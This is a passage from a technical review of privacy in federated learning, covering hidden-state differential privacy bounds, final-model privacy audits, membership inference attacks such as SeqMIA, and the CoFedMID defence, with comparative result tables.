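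When they inserted the gradient only every fifth or twenty-fifth step, their audit fell short of the bound. To find out whether a cleverer attacker could reach it, they also designed the loss, using a one-parameter model to which the target contributes only at the first step. After that, the other records push the model one way if it lies above a certain point and the other way if it lies below, so a small early difference determines which way the model moves from then on.

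With large batches and little noise, the last model leaked as much after 25 steps as after the first. With small batches and a lot of noise, it leaked less, but the leakage levelled off above zero. For a loss with constant gradients, the leakage would have fallen towards zero in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of steps.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, reached a similar conclusion with a loss that keeps a diary. Someone who sees every step can use the best possible test, which adds up one score per step:

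$$\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log\left(q\, \frac{p(v_i \mid \text{record used})}{p(v_i \mid \text{record not used})} + 1 - q\right)$$

Here *v_i* is the noisy value at step *i*, and *q* is the chance that the step uses the record. Annamalai's loss makes the training itself compute this sum. The single parameter stores the running total in its higher digits and the latest noisy value in its lower ones. At each step, the gradient depends on both and changes the parameter to store the updated total. Clipping would normally prevent such large changes, so the construction spreads them over a dataset of ten billion identical records. In 10,000 runs for each setting, the leak from the last model matched the composition bound at ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

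No theorem can therefore guarantee that hiding the intermediate models gives extra protection for every possible loss. But the construction uses ten billion zeros as training data and a loss that keeps a record of earlier steps, which is unlike real training. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary networks have some property that makes hiding the intermediate models worthwhile. Cebere and colleagues add that the construction implicitly needs batches that are large relative to the noise, the regime where they also found no benefit.

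Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, claim a positive result for federated averaging itself. Their clients clip their gradients and add noise to their uploads. The loss must be smooth but needn't be convex, and the bound covers only the last global model. With a constant step size η, *K* local steps per round and a smoothness constant *L*, they bound μ by its value for a single round times

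$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho+1}{\rho-1}}, \qquad \rho = (1+\eta L)^K$$

however many rounds follow. If ρ is 2, the factor is 1.73.

This bound can't be right for every smooth loss. A loss that is linear wherever training takes the model meets the assumption. If a client uses the record at every local step, the record then pushes the model the same way every time, and after 100 rounds the last model's μ is 10 times the one-round value, by the same sum as in the σ = 5 example. The formula also gives more privacy as ρ grows, although a larger ρ lets local training magnify differences more. A federation shouldn't reduce its noise because of this bound.

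*Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes the training algorithm instead of reanalysing the existing one. Several helper models train without noise on separate parts of the data, and a global model moves towards them with clipping and noise. The global model's update solves a convex problem even though the network's loss isn't convex, which allows a privacy bound that levels off as training continues. This could work well in a single data centre. Like the other hidden-state bounds, this one assumes that nobody outside sees the global model until training ends.

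### An estimate for the last model

Since proofs for ordinary networks are missing, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, propose an estimate. They calculate what the last model would leak if every record's loss were linear, so that its gradient never changed. If each step uses the record with probability *q*, the attacker has to tell apart

$$\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Binomial}(T, q) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 T)$$

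The binomial term counts how many of the *T* steps used the record. With *q* = 1 the result is √*T*/σ, the same as under full composition, and with a small *q* it can be much lower.

They compared the estimate with audits of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and of Google's language model Gemma 2, which they fine-tuned on conversations. An audit involves planting an unusual record in half of the training runs, attacking the resulting models and calculating the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success.

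| Model | Batch size | ε if every step is visible | Linear estimate for the last model | ε found by audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Image classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Image classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches made the official ε much larger but hardly changed the estimate, the audit result or the model's quality. Developers who publish only the finished model may therefore be using larger batches than they need.

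Steinke and colleagues found cases where the estimate is too low. In one, a penalty halves the model's parameters at every step, which partly erases both the old noise and the record's old contributions. Over three steps the true ε is at least 2.274, while the linear estimate gives 2.222. Errors of this type stayed within about 3% in the settings they tried. The estimate is far too low in two other cases, where a peculiar penalty or maliciously chosen training data makes the model store its own history and the leak reaches the composition bound. Steinke and colleagues consider these two cases too contrived to occur in practice. That is reasonable if the developer is honest, but a federation can't rule out malicious data if one of its clients is malicious.

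### Audits limited to the finished model

An audit gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks, because a better attack might find more. The bound also depends on the auditor's access. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes auditors who see the intermediate models, auditors who see only the final model but can interfere during training, and auditors who can only plant a record at the start and query the final model.

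Yoon, Jeung and No (2024), in *Adversarial Sample-Based Approach for Tighter Privacy Auditing in Final Model-Only Scenarios*, start from an attack's error rates and calculate

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

where FNR is the share of members that the attack misses. An attack that wrongly accuses 1% of non-members and misses 75% of members shows a μ of 2.33 − 0.67 = 1.65. In practice the auditor enters cautious upper limits for both error rates, since a limited number of training runs can make an attack look lucky.

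Most auditors plant an unusual image in the training data and measure the model's loss on it. Yoon and colleagues planted a blank image but queried the model with a different one, which they had optimised to separate models trained with and without the blank. On handwritten digits, with an official ε of 10, this raised the measured ε from 4.385 to 4.914. In the Gaussian form of differential privacy, an ε of 10 allows an attacker to find 14% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while an ε of 4.914 corresponds to about 2.4%. The remaining gap may mean that the training protects members better than the official ε implies, or that a better attack is possible.

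A defence can also produce a low audit result by interfering with the audit. Modi and colleagues add a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record during training and drops suspicious ones, and they prove that it leaves the formal privacy guarantee unchanged. With the filter in place, existing audits based on planted records measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost almost no accuracy. Modi and colleagues accept that either the true leakage has fallen or the audits are missing some of it. Planted records are usually made deliberately unusual, so they are easy to filter out. Real patients with rare conditions may have records that are unusual in the same way. Discarding those records protects the patients but also stops the model from learning from them, although Modi and colleagues found the effect on minority groups mild when the groups were large enough.

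### Artificial clients in a federated run

The audits above train hundreds or thousands of models, which a real federation can't afford. Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, found a way to measure the leak during a single training run:

1. They add about a thousand artificial clients to the federation.
2. Each artificial client picks a random direction and, whenever the server selects it, uploads an update of the maximum permitted length in that direction.
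3. After training, they compute the cosine between each direction and the finished model.
4. They compare these cosines with what a direction that never took part would give, and convert the difference into ε.

Step 4 needs no second training run, because the cosine of an unused random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, like that of the idealised non-member gradients earlier. For an observer who sees every round, the method takes the highest cosine between the direction and any single round's change, and compares it with the same figure for unused directions.

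The model was a next-word predictor with 4.1 million parameters, trained on posts from 341,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. Each user took part in exactly one of 2,048 rounds.

| Noise multiplier σ | Proven ε | Estimated ε, every round visible | Estimated ε, final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
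| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

The same training run gave ε values of 89.4 and 1.18. An ε of 89.4 lets an attacker identify participants with near certainty, while an ε of 1.18 lets an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion that somebody took part raise it to 27% at most. The thousand artificial clients lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

The estimates are not guarantees. The method can overestimate, since one estimate, 382, is above the proven limit of 300. At the highest noise, the estimate for an observer who sees every round is probably too low, because the largest of 2,048 cosines that arise by chance can hide the real one. Andrew and colleagues also warn that the estimate for the final model describes one powerful attack, not the worst case. A random direction tests how much of an update in that direction the finished model preserves, but not whether other clients'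 later training amplified it, as happens with the loss that Cebere and colleagues designed.

A second experiment, on handwritten characters from 3,383 writers, was closer to a federation with repeat participants because training made five passes over the writers. With σ = 0.16, the proven ε was 33.8. The estimated ε was 17.9 for an observer of every round and 1.20 for an observer of only the final model. When Andrew and colleagues let artificial clients take part two, four or eight times, the estimate for the final model rose sharply. Hospitals that train in every round would be at the high-participation end, where the proofs and Cebere and colleagues' audits also show little or no benefit from hiding the intermediate models.

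### Which members of a federation a guarantee covers

Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can often enforce the weaker threat model by computing the gradients in-house and not publishing checkpoints. A server that runs federated averaging can't do this, because its clients need the intermediate models. A hidden-state guarantee can therefore protect against a customer who queries the finished model, but not against a hospital that joined every round, for which the μ√*T* accounting applies.

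A guarantee that assumes the intermediate models stay hidden no longer applies to anyone who obtains a hospital's saved models. A guarantee based on composition still holds, because it already assumes the attacker has every intermediate model.

Phones are an intermediate case. Someone with one phone that joins one round sees very little, but Andrew and colleagues note that someone who controls many devices could collect some or all of the checkpoints. They suggest either training in a data centre on collected data, which gives up the main attraction of federated learning, or using secure hardware that lets a client train a model without being able to read it.

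If a hospital takes 50 noisy local steps before uploading its model, nobody else sees the first 49 models. Accounting that adds up the privacy loss of every local step assumes an observer who sees them all, and a hidden-state analysis of the local steps alone could in principle allow less noise. The negative results still apply within the round, so using less noise would require a proof for the kind of model that the hospitals train.

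### Noise from the client or from the server

Who adds the noise determines which attackers the guarantee limits. Suppose 100 clients each send an update of length at most 1, and the server averages them. One client changes the average by at most 0.01. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the guarantee limits anyone who receives the global model to a μ of 0.2 per round. It doesn't limit the server, which sees the updates before the noise is added.

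The clients can add the noise themselves, with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. Averaging 100 independent noise terms divides the standard deviation by 10, so the global model is just as noisy as before and the other clients still face a μ of 0.2. The server now sees noisy uploads, but each has a μ of 2. After 100 rounds the other clients' μ is 2 and the server's is 20, which is no protection. To hold the server to 0.2 per round, every client would have to add ten times as much noise, which would make the global model ten times noisier. With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the noisy uploads, so it also faces a μ of 0.2 without the extra noise, as long as the clients add their share.

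*Federated Learning of Nonlinear Temporal Dynamics with Graph Attention-based Cross-Client Interpretability* (2026) analyses two arrangements for clients that share internal states instead of whole models. In one, the clients add noise, which protects them against the server but distorts the data from which the server learns. In the other, the clients trust the server with noise-free data and need protection only from one another.

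*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (2025) analyses the whole sequence of updates that one client sends after adding noise, and shows that the server's models depend on that client's data only through this sequence. The privacy guarantee for the sequence therefore also bounds what the server, another client or an outsider can learn about that client's data from the models.

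### One record or a whole client

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one unit, which can be a single record or all of a client's data. Sun and colleagues use records, while Andrew and colleagues use whole users and have the server clip each user's complete update. Protecting a whole client also protects every record in it, but the amount of noise needed depends heavily on the number of clients.

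For a μ of 0.2 per round, the standard deviation of the noise in the average must be five times the largest change one client can make to it. With 10,000 phones in a round and updates of length 1, that is 0.0005 for each parameter. With ten hospitals it is 0.5, and over a million parameters the noise would be far larger than the updates. Protecting whole clients is therefore practical for phones, but hospitals will usually have to settle for protecting individual records.

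One person can have several records, which can weaken the guarantee for that person. If a patient has ten scans in a hospital's archive and the guarantee for one scan has a μ of 0.2, the guarantee for the patient can be as weak as a μ of 2. The hospital can fix this by clipping all of a patient's scans together as a single contribution.

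## Defences tested against an attacker who saved the rounds

Noise strong enough to give a useful privacy guarantee reduces accuracy, so many developers prefer defences supported by tests rather than proofs. Most of these defences are designed for a finished model that outsiders query. They protect less in a federation, where the server and the clients hold the weights from every round.

### Defences built for a finished model

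Output masking changes the answers a model gives to users. HAMP, a well-known defence, does this at query time by replacing the model's probabilities with those it gives to a random input, keeping only the order of the classes. HAMP also changes training by softening the labels and penalising confident predictions. A client or server with the weights can run the model directly and bypass the masking, so *United We Defend* tested only the training part of HAMP.

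Masking the output probabilities is a weak defence even against outsiders. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, queried a HAMP model with 18 flipped or shifted versions of each picture and recorded only whether each predicted label was right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attack found almost three times as many members as LiRA did using the masked probabilities.

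Other defences try to reduce overfitting. Mixup trains on blends of two records and their labels. RelaxLoss lowers the loss to a chosen level and raises it again when a batch drops below that level. Aerni and colleagues attacked HAMP and RelaxLoss models trained on CIFAR-10, first on ordinary pictures and then on 500 pictures with random wrong labels, which stood in for the most exposed records. The table shows the share of members the attacks found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

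| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Mislabelled pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.5% |
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.3% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| Differentially private training, ε ≈ 3,558 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |

RelaxLoss appears to protect ordinary images well but would leave a patient with a rare condition highly vulnerable to membership inference. Differentially private training did best, although an ε in the thousands gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. However, the attacker in these tests saw only the finished model.

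Even if the finished model leaks little about its training records, the copies that clients saved during training may leak more. An X-ray that no longer stands out in the finished model may still do so in the snapshot from round 15. Clients may also disagree about whether they need a defence. If one hospital limits how closely its model fits its patients' records and the others don't, the shared model responds differently to its records than to theirs. *United We Defend* showed that a defended client's records can then be hard to tell from records that no client holds, but easy to tell from those of undefended clients.

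### How CoFedMID works

*United We Defend* proposes CoFedMID, a defence for a group of clients that trust one another, such as hospitals under the same management. These clients form a coalition inside the federation, and the other clients train as usual. One member coordinates the coalition and sends the other members their instructions before training starts.

Each member trains on only some classes in each round, so each record is used less often and the model has less chance to memorize it. On CIFAR-100, every member gets 50 of the 100 classes in round 1, and the number falls steadily to 20 by round 100. The coordinator changes the classes from round to round and keeps the overlap between members small. In round 100, five members can still cover all 100 classes between them, but two can cover only 40, so the model depends on the other clients for the rest.

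Skipping records also lowers accuracy, so from round 10 each client reuses some of the records it would have skipped. It sorts its data by loss into ten groups and learns by trial which group improves the model most. The useful records tend to be difficult or unusual, which also makes them easier to identify as training data, so CoFedMID adds a penalty for high confidence on them. On CIFAR-100, one attack reached an AUC of 0.80 without this penalty and 0.59 with it.

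Finally, the members add noise that disappears when the server averages their uploads. Suppose that member *k* has weight *w_k* in the average and draws a random number *δ′_k*. The noise it adds is

$$\delta_k = \delta'_k - \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j^2} \sum_j w_j\,\delta'_j \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_k w_k\,\delta_k = 0$$

where the sums run over the coalition. Suppose two hospitals have weights 0.2 and 0.1 and draw 0.05 and 0.10. The formula gives them noise of −0.03 and 0.06, and 0.2 × (−0.03) + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0. The global model is then the same as it would be without noise, provided that every member uploads in that round and the server uses the expected weights.

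This noise hides much less than the masks in secure aggregation. Members add it only to the last layers, covering up to 30% of the parameters. It also seems to be a single number per member per round, since the paper calls it a scalar and counts it as one when calculating communication overhead. If so, a server could estimate the noise almost exactly by averaging the change over the roughly two million affected parameters, then subtract it.

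### Results when some clients use a defence

The main experiments had ten clients with similar data. Each client made one training pass over its data per round, for 100 rounds, and the attacker used a snapshot from every tenth round. The seven attacks were the loss series, the average cosine, the loss and cosine versions of FedMIA by Zhu and colleagues (FedMIA-I and FedMIA-II), the slopes of the loss and of the confidence, and the newer SeqMIA. The task for each attack was to separate 5,000 members from 10,000 non-members, 9,000 of which belonged to other clients.

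The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 when five of the ten clients used a defence. The undefended model was right on 46% of new pictures. An attacker can choose the best method available, so the table gives the strongest result as well as the average. (The averages are recalculated from the individual results, because some of the printed ones don't match.)

| Defence | Average AUC | Highest AUC | Highest share of members found at 0.1% FPR | Change in accuracy, points |
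|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.89 | 12.4% | – |
| Sparsification (dropping small changes) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 19.2% | −1 |
| Random noise | 0.66 | 0.74 | 12.5% | −18 |
| Differentially private training | 0.60 | 0.92 | 16.9% | −5 |
| Mixup | 0.60 | 0.80 | 14.9% | −6 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.71 | 0.83 | 16.4% | 0 |
| HAMP, training part | 0.62 | 0.77 | 15.0% | −10 |
| CoFedMID | 0.53 | 0.59 | 4.2% | −3 |

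Against the strongest attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, none of the six older defences did better than no defence. With CoFedMID, the strongest attack found about two thirds fewer members. When the CoFedMID coalition had only two clients, the highest attack AUC was 0.58, the best attack found 3.1% of members, and the model lost one point of accuracy.

CoFedMID also worked when the data were split unevenly. At β = 0.5, with two clients protected, it reduced the share of members that FedMIA-II found from 76% to 0.2%. On CIFAR-10 with a different network and two protected clients, RelaxLoss did better on average AUC (0.53 against CoFedMID's 0.57), but the attacks found more members at a low false-positive rate when clients used RelaxLoss.

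Most of the protection comes from training on fewer classes. With five clients protected on CIFAR-100, that step alone lowered SeqMIA's AUC from 0.89 to 0.59 and reduced accuracy by four points. Reusing records recovered two points of accuracy but raised the AUC to 0.64, and the cancelling noise brought the AUC back to 0.59.

### Results when every client uses a defence

When all ten clients used the same defence on CIFAR-100, its measured effectiveness differed greatly between two of the attacks. Each cell for an attack shows its AUC and the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

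| Defence | FedMIA-II | SeqMIA | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | 0.53, 1.4% | 0.98, 46.8% | −16 |
| Mixup | 0.58, 7.4% | 0.98, 25.5% | −21 |
| HAMP, training part | 0.64, 3.4% | 0.99, 59.7% | −14 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54, 0.5% | 0.69, 0.6% | −4 |

With private training, SeqMIA identified almost half of the members, more than four times as many as it found with no defence. A developer who ran only FedMIA-II would have concluded that private training hid nearly all of them.

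*SeqMIA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures five things about a record on each snapshot: the loss, the highest class probability, the spread of the probabilities, their entropy, and a version of entropy that accounts for the correct label. A recurrent neural network processes these measurements in order to produce a membership score, and learns to give more weight to the most informative snapshots.

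The order of the losses matters because members' losses settle down. In the last ten epochs of one training run on CIFAR-100, almost all members' losses fluctuated by less than 0.01, while more than half of the non-members' losses fluctuated by more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a simple network that ignored the order found 2.4% of members, while the recurrent network found 25.8% from the losses and 37.0% from all five measurements.

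Li and colleagues designed SeqMIA for outsiders, who imitate the training history by distilling the finished model. Adversarial regularization is a defence that trains a model to defeat a simulated membership attack, but on CINIC-10 it raised the share of members that SeqMIA found from 6.9% to 24.6%, even with an imitated history. Li and colleagues suggest that members take a larger part in this kind of training and so become more distinctive. The server in a federation doesn't have to imitate the history, and *United We Defend* ran SeqMIA on the models that the target client uploaded.

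### Why private training failed against SeqMIA

The result doesn't contradict any formal guarantee, because the noise was far too weak to provide a useful one. *United We Defend* tested noise multipliers σ of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, but didn't report ε or which value produced the published figures. At σ = 0.2, the most noise of the three, Li and colleagues calculated an ε of 1,523 for their own training run, and Aerni and colleagues calculated about 3,558 for theirs.

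A rough calculation for the federation gives a similar answer. The paper describes its method as protecting whole clients. If each upload carries noise with σ = 0.2, μ is 5 for one round and 50 for 100 rounds, and a μ of 50 corresponds to an ε of more than 1,400. SeqMIA's AUC and the share of members it found both match what an attacker would get with a μ of about 3, or an ε of about 17. The result would therefore be alarming under a guarantee of ε = 8, but not under one of ε = 1,400.

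Weak noise can still look effective against a weaker attacker. Li and colleagues tested private training on CIFAR-10 against the version of SeqMIA that sees only the finished model. With σ = 0.2, the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 12.0% to 0.3%. Clipping the gradients without adding noise had already cut it to 0.8%, though clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee. This test and the one by Aerni and colleagues support weak noise as protection for a finished model, but they are little evidence that it protects against a server that keeps the uploads.

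It is harder to explain why SeqMIA succeeded where FedMIA-II failed on the same federation. Noise greatly reduces the cosine. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a length of 200, while 2,048 clipped gradients at right angles to one another add up to a length of 45. The noise makes the update about 4.5 times longer and so shrinks every member's cosine by the same factor. It may affect the model's predictions much less, because most random changes to the parameters barely change them.

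The results of the loss-based attacks only partly support this explanation. With five clients using private training, the loss series still found 16.9% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than the 10.5% it found with no defence and about as many as SeqMIA. But the three loss-based attacks had AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 for SeqMIA. They follow fixed rules, such as treating a low loss as evidence of membership, whereas SeqMIA learns its rule from labelled examples and can pick up any consistent difference between members and non-members. The description of the federated version doesn't give the source of those examples. If they came from the target client, the attacker had information that a real server would rarely have.

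For the four defences that were also tested with all ten clients, SeqMIA's AUC rose with the number of protected clients:

| Defence | 2 clients protected | 5 clients | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Mixup | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| HAMP, training part | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The three older defences in the table work in different ways, but all of them reduced accuracy more as more clients adopted them. A less accurate global model fits everybody's records less well. When a client trains it on its own data, the client's records may stand out more from those of the other clients, which made up nine tenths of the non-members. Random noise doesn't fit this explanation, though. Going from two protected clients to five lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points, yet SeqMIA's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.74. Separate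 results for the two kinds of non-member would help test the explanation. For SeqMIA and the four defences in the table, the pattern goes against the paper's argument that defences are weaker when only some clients use them.

### Attacks that take CoFedMID into account

An attacker who knows how a defence works can adapt to it, and *United We Defend* tested one way of doing so. The attacker identifies the clients in the coalition, for example from their internet addresses, and averages their uploads. This removes the cancelling noise, and the attacker then runs four of the attacks on the averaged model.

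With five members on CIFAR-100, SeqMIA's AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.66, but it found no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. FedMIA-II's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.55, and the share of members it found rose from 0.5% to 5.4%. The same attack on the average of undefended clients found 1.5%. The paper describes the protection as comparable to that in the ordinary tests, which is fair for the AUCs but not for the most exposed records.

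The paper doesn't report any stronger adaptive attack, and several seem worth trying. A server could estimate each member's noise and subtract it, as described above. It could also try to work out which classes a client trained on in each round, since the last layer has separate parameters for each class, and then use only the rounds that involved the target record's class. CoFedMID assumes that all members are honest, but a dishonest coordinator would already know the classes and the noise because it assigns both.

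The tests also measured how well the defences protect ordinary records. RelaxLoss looked safe on that measure until Aerni and colleagues attacked mislabelled pictures. CoFedMID deliberately reuses difficult records, so a hospital should want it to face the same test before relying on it to protect patients with rare conditions.

### Which protection covers which attacker

In the table, "partly" means the defence weakens some attacks while others still succeed. The rows on differential privacy assume enough noise for a small ε. The accuracy figures for the second and third rows come from the CIFAR-100 tests.

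| Protection | User who can only query | Client that saved the global models | Server with separate uploads | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output masking | Partly | No | No | Users lose the true probabilities |
| Mixup, RelaxLoss or HAMP's training part | Partly | Partly | Partly | 0 to 21 points of accuracy |
| CoFedMID | Not tested | Mostly, for ordinary records | Mostly, for ordinary records | 1 to 4 points of accuracy, about 1.4 times the training time, and trust in the coalition |
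| Secure aggregation | No | No | Hides each upload but not the sum | Extra computing and communication |
| Differential privacy, noise added by the server | Yes | Yes | No | Accuracy |
| Differential privacy, noise added by each client | Yes | Yes | Yes, with much more noise | Much more accuracy |
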